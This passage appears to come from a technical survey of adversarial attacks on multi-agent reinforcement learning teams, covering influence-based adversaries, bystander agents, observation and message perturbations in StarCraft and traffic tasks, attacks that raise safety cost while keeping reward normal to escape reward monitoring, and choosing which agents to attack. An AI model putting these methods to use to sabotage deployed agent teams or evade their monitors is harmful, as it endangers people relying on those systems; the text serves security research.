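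A common measure of influence is mutual information. Let $a^\alpha$ be the adversary's current action and $a_i$ the next action of victim $i$. Leaving out the current state and the other agents' actions, on which every term depends, the mutual information is

$$I(a^\alpha; a_i) = H(a_i) - H(a_i \mid a^\alpha)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which knowing the adversary's action reduces uncertainty about the victim's. This makes it a poor reward for an attacker. An adversary that steps left whenever its teammates are about to go left makes their actions easy to predict, so it earns a high score without changing what they do.

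Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term. The first term is largest when the victim acts completely at random, but random actions aren't necessarily the most harmful. They replace randomness with a target action $\tau_i$ for each victim. For a choice among a few actions, the bonus is

$$I_t = -\sum_i \Big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^\alpha}\big[p(\cdot \mid s_t, a, \mathbf{a}_t)\big] - \mathbf{1}(\tau_i) \Big\rVert_1$$

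Here $p$ is a network that learns to predict the victim's next action from the state $s_t$, the adversary's action $a$ and the victims' current actions $\mathbf{a}_t$. The prediction is averaged over the actions the adversary might take, and $\mathbf{1}(\tau_i)$ assigns probability 1 to the target action. If the target is "north" and the predicted probabilities of "north", "east" and "attack" are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the distance is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6, so the bonus for this victim is −1.6. If the adversary's behaviour changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the bonus rises to −0.8.

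A second reinforcement learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", chooses the targets. Training repeats these steps:

1. Play episodes with the current adversary, while the oracle names a target action for each victim.
2. Update the network that predicts the victims' actions.
3. Update the oracle with PPO, rewarding it for the team's failure.
4. Update the adversary with PPO, using the reward for the team's failure plus $\lambda I_t$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus.

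The oracle's job resembles that of the director in PA-AD, but the adversary has to bring about the target action through its own behaviour, because it can't compute a false observation to produce it. The oracle learns which targets are achievable. It sees the whole state, but the attacker needs it only during training.

Li and colleagues tested AMI on six battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and six MuJoCo tasks in which several agents control different joints of one robot. AMI did more damage than four other attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the adversary's teammates reached the enemy at different times and spread their fire over many targets. On a task with the HalfCheetah robot, keeping the second term of the mutual information made the attack weaker than an adversarial policy with no influence bonus.

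They then trained an adversary in simulation and transferred it to a group of ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The adversary's reward was the distance between the robots, so it could earn some reward just by driving away. Under the other four attacks, it only drove away, and the other nine robots gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine left the group and joined the adversary. AMI's advantage was statistically significant over ten trials per method, but the effect was modest.

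Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a team may fail under AMI simply because it has lost a useful member. In their experiments, making one team member act at random greatly increased the failure rate. This doesn't explain why AMI beat the other attacks, since they also took over a teammate, but it does mean that the team's total drop in performance overstates the adversary's influence on the others. Comparing the team's performance under AMI with its performance when a teammate acts at random or does nothing would separate the two effects.

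### Bystanders

Peng and colleagues studied attacks by "neutral" agents, which share the environment with the victims but are neither opponents nor teammates and take no direct part in the task. In StarCraft II, these agents are extra units that don't attack the victims, and in a driving simulator they are other cars on the road.

Adversarial bystanders usually can't see the victims' reward or the whole state. Peng and colleagues assume only that the bystanders learn at the end of each episode whether the victims succeeded. They train a network with memory to assign a reward to every step from the bystanders' observations, so that the rewards add up to a score based on the final result. These rewards indicate which of the bystanders' earlier actions probably helped.

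| Task | Victims' success without attack | Victims' success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Junction, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

The effects are large, but they don't show that the victims were confused. Three hostile cars can block a motorway or cause a crash however well the victims drive, and StarCraft units can get in each other's way. A test with masked victims, like the one in You Shall Not Pass, would help separate misleading behaviour from obstruction.

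Retraining the victims as a defence again worsened their performance without an attack. In one StarCraft task, it raised their success under attack from 0% to 80% but reduced their success without an attack from 95% to 35%. A defence designed for two-player games kept success at 82% in the one-against-one battle, but success fell to 38% after the number of attackers changed and they trained again.

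### What access these attacks require

An attacker can easily get an agent into the victim's environment on a public Go server or an open road, but taking over a member of a team is harder. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hijack a robot or join an open system, such as a computing network that accepts outside machines. They assume that the attacker can't choose which member to control, and in their simulations the attacker always controls the first agent.

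The greater obstacle is the amount of training the attack needs. Peng and colleagues needed about two million episodes to train two bystanders for the battle of eight soldiers against eight. Nobody could stage that many encounters with real cars, so the attacker needs a simulator and a copy of the victim's policy. For AMI, the simulator must also supply the full state and the adversary's reward during training, but not the victims' reward. An attacker can easily meet these requirements for a program that anyone can download, such as KataGo, but would find it much harder for a car maker's private software.

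An attacker without a copy of the target agent would have to train against a similar system and rely on the attack transferring. The cyclic adversary succeeded in only 3.5% to 6.1% of games against Go programs it had not trained against, but even a rate that low may be enough for an attacker trying to cause a single car crash.

All these attacks also assume that the victim's policy stays fixed while the adversary learns. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic for safety-critical systems, because developers usually test a policy and then freeze it to avoid introducing new faults. Freezing the policy also gives an attacker time to find a weakness and use it repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues propose updating the victim while adversaries are still learning to exploit it, but each update to a car or robot would need safety testing.

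## What changes when the victim belongs to a team

An attacker can harm a team by perturbing what one member observes while that member keeps following its own policy. Methods developed for single agents work for this, so attacking a team may not be a new problem.

### Teams and how they learn

A cooperative team consists of several agents that share one reward. The standard description is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each step goes as follows:

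1. Every agent receives its own observation, which usually shows only part of the state.
2. Every agent chooses an action, using only its own past observations and actions.
3. The environment moves to a new state that depends on all the actions together, and pays one reward to the whole team.

Many experiments use battles from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), which is built on the strategy game StarCraft II. On the map 2s3z, two Stalkers (which shoot from a distance) and three Zealots (which fight at close range) face an identical army run by the game's scripted program. Each unit on the learning side is controlled by a separate agent, which sees the position, health and type of every unit within a radius of nine, along with the last actions of visible teammates. The team earns reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning.

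Developers usually train such a team centrally and then let its members act separately. During training, the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations, but afterwards each agent has only its own observations. A living unit on 2s3z has up to ten actions (four moves, stopping, or attacking one of five enemies), so the team of five has up to 100,000 joint actions. Learning a separate value for each joint action would be impractical, and a single unit couldn't look up the best one because it doesn't see what the others see.

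QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solves this with two kinds of network. Each agent has a network that gives a Q-value $Q_i$ for each of its own actions. A mixing network then combines the Q-values of the chosen actions into a value for the team:

$$Q_{tot} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n) \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

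The function $f_s$ depends on the full state $s$. The condition on the right means that raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team's value, $Q_{tot}$. So if every agent picks its own best action, the team gets the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. Finding it this way takes 50 comparisons instead of 100,000. After training, the developers can discard the mixing network.

The individual Q-values are not expected returns, so comparing them across agents can mislead an attacker. Suppose that in some state the mixing network computes $0.5\,Q_1 + 2\,Q_2$. If agent 1 takes an action whose own Q-value is 2 below its best, the team's value falls by 1. Agent 2 lowers the team's value by the same amount with an action only 0.5 below its best. An attacker who compares the two agents' own Q-values would wrongly conclude that agent 1's mistake is four times as bad.

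### How far a team is like one large agent

One can treat the whole team as a single agent. On 2s3z, this agent's observation is the five units' observations joined together, and its action is their five actions together. If the attacker may change every number in every observation by up to $\epsilon$, the joint observation has the same infinity-norm budget. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that a worst-case adversary exists for any fixed team policy. Their proof repeats the single-agent construction, with the adversary's reward set to the negative of the team's. They assume that each agent reacts only to its current input. If the agents have memories, as QMIX agents usually do, the attacker's state must include those memories.

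The attacker can also treat one member as the victim and the rest of the team as part of its environment, because the teammates' policies no longer change. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) uses this argument for attackers who control team members directly. A single attacker with a partial view then faces a partially observable decision problem, and several attackers face a decentralized one (a Dec-POMDP). An optimal attack exists in both cases.

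In principle, then, attacking a fixed set of team members poses no new problem. The comparison with a single large agent works less well for defence, because members of a team that can't communicate have no way to compare the five observations and notice that two of them contradict each other. Han and colleagues therefore argue that single-agent defences don't carry over, because the attacker can give each member a different false picture of the same state. They also found that a team, like a single agent, may have no policy that is best from every starting state.

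Even an attacker can't tell from the comparison which members to target, and many experiments don't address this problem. For example, the random-noise and FGSM attacks in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) target a randomly chosen member at every step.

The attacker also can't rely on the team's own value estimates. QMIX's training targets are calculated as if every agent will act as well as possible from the next step on, and its training data contain little sustained misbehaviour. In Samvelyan and colleagues' experiments, each agent soon acted at random on only 5% of steps, so the chance of a given agent doing so on all of the next ten steps was about one in ten trillion. An attacker can easily cause ten bad actions in a row, but the mixing network has been trained on almost no examples of what follows.

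The structure of QMIX adds another error. Rashid and colleagues give the example of two agents who each choose A or B. The team earns 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A, and 1 if they differ. Both agents must rank B above A to reach the best result, so the mixing network must value "A and B" at least as highly as "A and A", although the true payoffs are 1 and 2. QMIX still learns the correct value of the best joint action. Its errors are in the values of the other joint actions, which a working team avoids but may take under attack.

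Teammates can also reduce the damage or add to it. If one unit stops firing, another may take over its target, so an action that looks harmful may do little damage. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that exploits this response by striking one agent and then the teammates that react. Teammates may instead worsen the damage by following the victim, as one of the real robots did when a controlled teammate drove away.

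These effects can spread even when the teammates' observations are accurate. On 2s3z, a perturbation that makes a Stalker retreat changes what its teammates correctly observe about its position and last action. Once it moves out of sight, they can't tell whether it is far away or dead. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduces a later version of the benchmark, notes that the original has no explicit communication after training, so the teammates have no other way to find out.

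### Attacking one Stalker

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) describe *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the first study of attacks on cooperative teams. They attacked a QMIX team on 2s3z by perturbing the observations of one of its two Stalkers. They chose this victim in advance, reasoning that a real attacker might gain access to one machine in a network but not all of them.

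Their attack has two stages, like several of the single-agent attacks. The first stage chooses a harmful action for the victim, and the second finds a false observation that makes the victim take it. They compared five ways of choosing the action:

- pick any available action at random;
- pick the action with the lowest Q-value in the victim's own network ("locally worst");
- pick the action that gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$ in the mixing network ("QMIX worst");
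- train a DQN adversary to choose the victim's actions so that the team earns as little as possible ("learned");
- train the same adversary with a penalty on actions whose Q-value is far below that of the victim's preferred action ("learned with penalty").

To test the first stage alone, they replaced the Stalker's actions directly and played 500 games with each method.

| Choice of the Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Games won |
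|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| QMIX worst | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Locally worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned with penalty | 9.35 | 0% |

The paper's text gives the unattacked team's win rate as 98.9%, not 99.8%, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

The two "worst action" methods gave almost the same result, as expected from the structure of QMIX. With the teammates' actions fixed, $Q_{tot}$ can't rise when the victim's own Q-value falls, so the action with the victim's lowest Q-value also minimizes $Q_{tot}$. Once the victim is chosen, the mixing network therefore doesn't help the attacker find a worse action. It could still help the attacker choose between victims, because it contains the weights that make their Q-values comparable.

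The learned adversary did more damage because it planned ahead. Under the two "worst action" methods, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and was still hiding when its team lost. Under the learned adversary, it hid until its teammates were nearly defeated, then approached the enemy and usually died too. It sometimes lured teammates along.

Most of the damage required no such planning. Random actions alone lowered the team's reward by 8.90 points, compared with 10.61 under the learned adversary, and reduced its win rate to 3.4%. The two armies on 2s3z are equal, so a team that loses the use of one unit has to fight four against five. The experiment shows that the team depends heavily on each member, but it is weak evidence that the attack exploits cooperation. A test in which the Stalker stood still, or was missing from the start, would show how much harm comes from its absence.

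### Producing the chosen action

The second stage was harder than in Atari games because the victim's observation has only 96 numbers. In a linear model, the attack would be about 10 times as effective as random noise, compared with 168 times for an Atari agent. Plain FGSM, which aims for any wrong action, left the team winning 28.7% of its games and did less harm than making the Stalker act at random.

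Lin and colleagues then adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an older method for image classifiers. It looks for inputs that raise the score of the target action and lower the scores of the others. Few single inputs do this for a reinforcement learning agent. If the Stalker's health goes up, for instance, nearly all its Q-values go up too, because the team is more likely to win whatever it does next. The adapted attack therefore changes two inputs at a time:

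1. For each pair of inputs, add up their effects on the target action's Q-value, and do the same for the sum of the other actions' Q-values.
2. Discard the pair if both totals have the same sign. Otherwise, multiply the sizes of the two totals to get the pair's score.
3. Change both inputs of the highest-scoring pair by a fixed step, in the direction that raises the target action's Q-value.
4. Repeat until the victim chooses the target action or the attacker reaches the limit on repetitions.

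Suppose that raising one input by 1 adds 0.5 to the target's Q-value and 0.3 to the sum of the others, while raising a second input by 1 lowers the target's Q-value by 0.1 and the sum by 0.6. Neither input is useful alone, because each moves both quantities in the same direction. Raising both inputs adds 0.4 to the target's Q-value and lowers the sum of the others by 0.3, for a score of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In the final version, called d-JSMA, the attacker starts with small steps and tries larger ones if those fail.

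Perturbing the Stalker's observations with d-JSMA and the penalised adversary lowered the team's reward by 10.62, almost as much as controlling the Stalker directly (10.65). The team lost all 100 test games.

However, the perturbation was much larger than in the first Atari attacks. Its L1 norm averaged 8.33 over 96 inputs that each run from −1 to 1, which is about 4% of the range per input, compared with 0.1% per pixel in the Atari attacks. Because 8.33 is an average, we can infer little from it about what an attacker could do under a strict limit at every step. Some of the inputs are discrete, so a slightly altered value may be impossible in the game, but Lin and colleagues found no major difference when they changed only the continuous inputs.

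Their reason for adding the penalty is doubtful. They observed that an action is harder to induce when its Q-value is far below that of the preferred action. The locally worst action has the largest gap by definition, so it should be the hardest to induce. Yet with the smallest fixed step, JSMA reduced the team's wins to 2% when the target was the locally worst action, compared with 83% when the learned adversary chose the target and 81% when the penalty was added. With the largest fixed step, the locally worst action also needed the smallest average perturbation. One possible explanation is that a small perturbation is enough to keep a Stalker hidden once it has hidden, whereas the learned adversary later has to send it towards the enemy. The penalty improved the final attack by only 0.08 points of reward.

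All these results come from one map with one choice of victim. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) points out that battles in this benchmark start from nearly identical positions and that the observations contain no randomness. An adversary can therefore train on almost the same opening it faces in testing. Less predictable battles might be harder to attack in this way.

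### Attacking the messages between agents

In teams that communicate, an attacker can change the messages between agents instead of tampering with their sensors. In their 2023 survey, Standen and colleagues note that this overlaps with observation attacks, because a received message is often part of the agent's input. But messages travel over a network, where an attacker may be able to intercept them without access to any sensor. When agents have learned what messages to send, people may not be able to interpret them, so even a large change can go unnoticed.

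The same researchers tested such attacks in *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026). On each attacked step, their white-box attacker changes some of the messages one agent receives. The attacker chooses the victim, the messages and the steps by calculating where a small change would have the most effect. It then uses PGD to compute the perturbation, with an L2 limit of 1 on each message.

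They compared two kinds of communication. In the first, agents send each other their full observations. In the second, called RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), agents learn when to send each of four fixed messages. The table shows the team's average reward when the attacker attacked on about half the steps and tried to make the victim choose the action with its lowest Q-value.

| Task | Shared observations: no attack | Under attack | RIAL: no attack | Under attack |
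|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Hunting prey on a grid | 42.4 | 34.6 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| Hunting prey with diagonal moves | 35.6 | 24.0 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| Traffic, one junction | −1.33 | −9.82 | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| Traffic, four junctions | −28.2 | −218.4 | −25.8 | −24.9 |

The attack had its largest effect in the traffic task with four junctions, where up to 20 cars decide whether to stop or go. Each car sees only a short distance and depends on the others' reports. When the cars shared observations, the attack raised the average number of collisions per episode from 0.14 to 18.03, although it misled only one car at a time.

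RIAL looks almost immune outside the navigation task, but the comparison favours it. Its messages are pairs of numbers, each 1 or −1, so two different messages are at least 2 apart. The attacker can move a message by at most 1, which is only halfway to the nearest alternative. The experiment didn't test replacing one valid message with another, which someone intercepting messages on a real network could do. The replacement would also pass a format check.

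Changing the victim's action did not always hurt the team. In the four-junction task with shared observations, one of the simpler attacks changed the action on every step it attacked, but the reward fell only from −28.2 to −29.4 because the attack chose cars and moments at which stopping or going made little difference. Another attack, used on about a quarter of the steps, raised the reward in the navigation task from 1.56 to 2.04. The victim's preferred action can't have been the best one in those cases. Standen and colleagues conclude that they were wrong to assume a well-trained team with accurate Q-values. An attacker who relies on a team's Q-values may therefore raise the team's reward.

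### Raising danger while the reward stays high

The attacks on teams described so far all try to lower the reward, which an operator is likely to monitor. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies teams that learn to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The attacker tries to raise the safety cost without lowering the reward. It perturbs the observations of a few randomly chosen team members and has access to the full state, the policies and the critics.

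The combined effect of the members' actions on safety may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two cars drive side by side, one metre apart. If only one drifts 0.6 metres towards the other, they don't touch, but if both do, they collide. An attacker who plans for each car separately would see no benefit in either drift.

Teammates may also make room for a car that drifts, which Zhu and colleagues call cooperative resistance. Their MinMax attack takes both effects into account when it chooses target actions $a_M$ for the attacked members:

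$$a_M^* = \arg\max_{a_M} \min_{v} Q\big(s, (a_M,\, a_U + v)\big)$$

Here $a_U$ contains the other members' normal actions and $v$ is a limited adjustment to them. In the cost-critic version, $Q$ is the expected safety cost. The attacker looks for actions that remain dangerous even if the teammates respond in the most helpful way. PGD then finds the false observations that bring the victims' actions closest to these targets. The formula is conservative because it lets teammates respond immediately, while real teammates act at the same time as the victims and can respond only at the next step.

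In one test, six agents worked together to turn an object with simulated robotic hands. The attacker perturbed three of them with an infinity-norm budget of 0.06. The table gives the safety cost for teams trained with four different algorithms, with the task reward in brackets. The single-agent method is also designed to produce a high safety cost, but it doesn't account for how the teammates respond.

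| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Single-agent method | MinMax, cost version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 (526.3) | 128.8 (497.4) | 122.6 (528.0) | 129.8 (537.6) |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 (618.7) | 0.0 (597.4) | 18.6 (623.5) | 21.4 (626.6) |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 (632.9) | 8.1 (609.7) | 20.8 (630.0) | 26.3 (634.9) |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 (542.7) | 46.9 (501.9) | 42.2 (546.8) | 46.8 (552.4) |

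MinMax raised the cost in every case and also raised the reward slightly. This can happen because safe training often makes agents give up some reward to stay within the cost limit, and the attack can push them back towards actions that earn more reward but are more dangerous. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise raised the cost just as much, but it also lowered the reward, so an operator would have been more likely to notice it.

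The evidence that an attacker needs to plan for the whole team is weaker. Against MAPPO-Lag, the single-agent method achieved 87% of MinMax's cost, and the difference of 2.8 is small compared with the reported variation of more than 9 in each figure. Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the added cost that grows with the square of the number of attacked agents but only in proportion to $\epsilon$, and they suggest that attacking more members may therefore do more harm than using larger perturbations. However, an upper bound only limits how large the added cost can be, and the measured costs for one, two and three attacked agents were 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4, which grow much more slowly than the square of the number of agents.

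The attack is hidden only from operators who monitor just the reward. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing the critic's predicted safety cost with the actual cost, and raising an alarm when the cost rises while the reward looks normal. They did not test whether an attacker could evade this monitor by raising the cost more slowly.

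## Which agents in a team to attack

An attacker who can tamper with five robots in a team of 100 has to decide which five. Lin and colleagues attacked one Stalker in StarCraft, which they chose in advance. Several later methods choose the victims as part of the attack, and some choose again at every step.

### The size of the problem

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ agents, $K$ the set of $k$ victims and $\nu$ the rule that produces their perturbations. The attacker wants the set and the rule that give the lowest team return $J$:

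$$\min_{K \subseteq N,\; |K| = k} \;\; \min_{\nu} \; J(K, \nu)$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case attack on a fixed set of victims, which single-agent methods can approximate. The outer minimum, over the choice of victims, is new in the team setting. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five agents out of 100. If training an adversary for one set took an hour, trying every set would take about 8,600 years. An attacker who can choose new victims at each step has more than $10^{78}$ possible sequences over ten steps.

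Choosing when to attack also involves a huge number of combinations, but the attacker can decide one step at a time, seeing the result of attacking or waiting before deciding again. When choosing victims, however, the attacker has to predict how their errors will combine, because agents attacked at the same step act simultaneously. The preference-gap rule can't predict this because it is based only on a single agent's preferences.

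Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that choosing which $k$ agents to attack is NP-hard. Their proof uses a team in which the damage from attacking any set of agents is easy to calculate. Each agent has a list of machines, and attacking the agent shuts down every machine on its list. Some machines appear on several lists, and the team's reward is the number of machines still running. The attacker therefore has to find the $k$ lists that together cover the most machines, which is the maximum coverage problem, well known to be NP-hard.

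### Easy to fool, costly to lose, or influential

An agent may be a good target because a small perturbation changes its action, because the team loses a lot when it acts wrongly, or because its behaviour changes what its teammates do. An agent can have one of these properties without the others. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) criticises earlier attacks that only mislead the victim into an unexpected action, because one agent's poor action doesn't necessarily make the team fail.

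Suppose a team has three robots with these invented values:

| Robot | Chance that the attack changes its action | Direct loss | Further loss through teammates | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Carrier | 30% | 7 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Leader | 50% | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |

The scout is the easiest to fool, the carrier's mistakes cause the largest loss, and the leader has the most harmful influence. The carrier's further loss is negative because its teammates pick up some of what it drops. With this attack, the leader is the best target. An attacker who could control any robot outright would choose the carrier, for a loss of 5 instead of 4. The best target therefore depends on both the attack and the team.

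*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* trains one agent under the attacker's control to influence its teammates into taking bad actions. An attacker who perturbs observations can also exploit an agent's influence on its teammates, but must first fool that agent.

### When losses do not add up

Scoring agents one by one can also miss the worst combination. Suppose robots A and B back each other up, so that either can do the other's job, while robot C works alone:

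| Victims | Team's loss |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 3 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 4 |
| A and B | 10 |

A greedy attacker first picks the agent whose attack does the most damage alone, then the agent that adds the most damage to that choice. With two victims allowed, it picks C and then A or B, for a loss of 4. It misses the worst pair, A and B, which would cause a loss of 10, because attacking either one alone does less damage than attacking C.

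Greedy selection does carry a guarantee if the losses are submodular, which means that a victim adds less damage the more victims there already are. Write $L(S)$ for the loss from attacking the set $S$. Then for any set $S$ contained in a larger set $T$, and any agent $i$ outside both,

$$L(S \cup \{i\}) - L(S) \;\ge\; L(T \cup \{i\}) - L(T)$$

If, in addition, an extra victim never reduces the loss, greedy selection achieves at least $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$ of the largest possible loss. This is 75% for two victims, 67% for five, and never less than 63%. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978. The bound holds because adding the $k$ best victims together would close the whole gap between the current loss and the maximum, so at least one of them would close at least $1/k$ of it alone. The greedy attacker does at least that well at every pick.

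Robots A and B break the condition. The team loses 1 if the attacker targets B alone, but loses 9 more if the attacker adds B to an attack on A. Greedy selection reaches only 40% of the maximum here. The machine lists in the NP-hardness proof satisfy the condition, because a machine that appears on two lists can shut down only once. Greedy selection therefore works fairly well when agents' failures overlap, but can fail badly when agents cover for each other. Since engineers often build in backups to make a team reliable, an attacker can't assume that the guarantee applies.

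Some victims are also hard to attack together. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (2023) studies a simpler problem, in which agents repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards and learn together which is best. Suppose one agent can choose only X or Y and does best with X, while another can choose only Y or Z and does best with Y. The attacker has to push the first agent towards Y to mislead it, but has to make Y look bad to mislead the second. The paper calls such agents conflicting, because no attacker can mislead both with little tampering, and uses a greedy search to look for the largest group without conflicts.

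### Searching one step at a time

In their attack c-MBA, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, try to push the team towards a failure state, such as a robot that has stopped moving. A learned model $f$ predicts the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. At each step, the attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\Delta,\, w} \; d\big(f(s, a),\, s_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

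$$\text{with} \quad a_i = \pi_i(s_i + w_i \Delta_i), \quad \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon, \quad w_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_i w_i = k$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $\Delta_i$ is the perturbation for agent $i$, and the switch $w_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ is a victim. Like the exact problem of choosing time steps, this is a mixed integer program. Pham and colleagues relax it by letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1:

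1. A neural network reads the team's state and gives each agent a weight, with all weights adding up to 1.
2. The attacker multiplies each agent's perturbation by its weight and predicts the next state.
3. Gradient steps adjust the perturbations and the network to bring the prediction closer to failure.
4. After a set number of rounds, the attacker keeps the perturbations of the $k$ agents with the largest weights and drops the others.

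An agent with a weight of 0.4 receives 40% of its perturbation during planning but all of it in the attack, so the perturbation may no longer be the best one. In a second version, the attacker keeps the selected victims but recomputes their perturbations. This version did at least as well as the first.

Each test team operated a simulated robot, with different agents controlling different joints. On HalfCheetah with six agents and $\epsilon = 0.05$, learned selection produced a reduction in reward 33% larger than a fixed choice of victim did, 35% larger than a "greedy" choice and 80% larger than a random one. On Ant with four agents, the reduction was up to 30% larger than with a fixed victim. Pham and colleagues also report an advantage of up to 267% over random selection on Ant, but elsewhere they give the same figure for the advantage of their second version over their first, so one of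 the two may be a mistake. On HalfCheetah with two agents, learned selection was about as good as random.

The "greedy" attacker in this experiment tries every possible set of victims at each step and picks the set whose predicted next state is closest to the failure state. It searches the one-step problem more thoroughly than the relaxation does, yet it did less damage. In most cases, greedy and random selection both did less damage than always attacking the best fixed victim. Closeness to the failure state after one step is evidently a poor predictor of damage over an episode. One possible reason is that errors build up when the attacker keeps disturbing the same leg, while a leg left alone has time to recover.

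Zhou and Liu replace the failure state with a Q-function for the whole team, which they train on the finished team's behaviour with some random actions mixed in. They don't reuse the team's own mixing network because it is built on the assumption that every agent acts well. Their attacker then uses differential evolution to search for the victims and actions with the lowest team Q-value. It starts with 400 random candidates, each listing the victims and their actions. To make a new candidate, it adds half the difference between two candidates to a third, then mixes the result with an existing candidate. The new candidate replaces the existing one if its Q-value is lower. A targeted attack then searches for false observations that make the victims take the chosen actions.

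This search needs no gradients of the Q-function, and the attacker can change the number of victims without retraining anything. But agent numbers are only labels, so adding and subtracting them gives the search little useful direction. In a small team, the attacker may not need the search because they could try every combination. With eight agents and 14 actions each, there are only 5,488 combinations of two victims and their actions, about as many as the search examines in 14 rounds.

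### Estimating the damage in a large team

Li, Mao and colleagues tested teams of 50 to 400 agents. Their attacker chooses the victims at the start of an episode, keeps them until the end and, in the main experiments, controls their actions completely. They split the problem into an upper level, which chooses the victims using an estimate of the damage, and a lower level, which trains an adversary only for the final choice of victims.

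The estimate is a value function $V^i(s_i, \mu, \epsilon_i, \xi)$ for each agent. It takes in the agent's own state $s_i$, the distribution $\mu$ of all the agents' states, the attacker's degree of control over the agent ($\epsilon_i$, from 0 to 1) and the average degree of control over the team ($\xi$). This is a mean-field description, in which an agent responds to the average of its teammates instead of to each one. The attacker learns the function from recordings of the normal team and subtracts a penalty at every step:

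$$(\epsilon_i + \xi + \epsilon_i \xi)\, \lVert Q^i \rVert_q$$

The three terms stand for the agent's own bad actions, its teammates' bad actions and the combination of both. The norm comes from the same reasoning as FGSM. An agent's expected return is linear in its action probabilities, with the Q-values as weights, so the attacker can estimate the worst case without training an adversary for it.

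The penalty is too large in some states. If an agent's three actions all have a Q-value of 10, changing its action doesn't reduce the expected reward, but the Q-values still sum to 30. This happens because the formula leaves out the constraint that probabilities must add up to 1. The estimates still predicted the reward after training an adversary well, with a correlation of 0.97 in Battle, a fight between two armies on a grid, and 0.91 in Taxi, where drivers look for customers.

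With these estimates, one version of the method greedily adds the agent with the largest predicted drop, and another uses reinforcement learning to pick the victims one at a time. The table shows rewards for some of the 18 tasks. Lower rewards mean more damage, and rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Victims | Random choice | Evolutionary search | Greedy version | Reinforcement learning version |
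|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 8 of 64 | 298 | 301 | 288 | 282 |
| Battle | 18 of 144 | 731 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| Battle | 36 of 144 | 250 | 155 | 86 | 86 |
| Taxi | 4 of 100 | 34 | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| Taxi | 16 of 100 | 172 | 141 | 154 | 187 |

Each version beat all five alternative methods in 17 of the 18 tasks. The exception is the last row, where the reinforcement learning version did less damage than random selection. The gain in the first row is small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 77 points for random selection. The 225-point advantage with 18 victims out of 144 is much clearer.

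In Li, Mao and colleagues' experiments, choosing victims by reinforcement learning beat greedy selection in four of the six comparisons with the fewest victims, two of the six with an intermediate number and four of the six with the most. These results don't show that reinforcement learning is better when there are many victims, as the paper suggests.

A more serious limitation is that the estimate depends on how many teammates are under attack but not on which ones. For a given number of fully controlled victims, the worst set according to the estimate is always the agents with the largest individual drops, which an attacker could find by sorting. This method would miss robots A and B. The paper's proof that splitting the problem preserves the best choice can hardly hold for every team, because sorting quickly computed estimates would then solve an NP-hard problem. The simplification is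 more reasonable for a large group of similar agents than for a small team of specialists.

According to the estimates, the vulnerable agents in Battle are at the front, where they meet the enemy most often, and those in Taxi are near the centre of the map, where most customers are. A rule that picks the agents with the most neighbours did poorly in Battle because it favours agents in the middle of the crowd.

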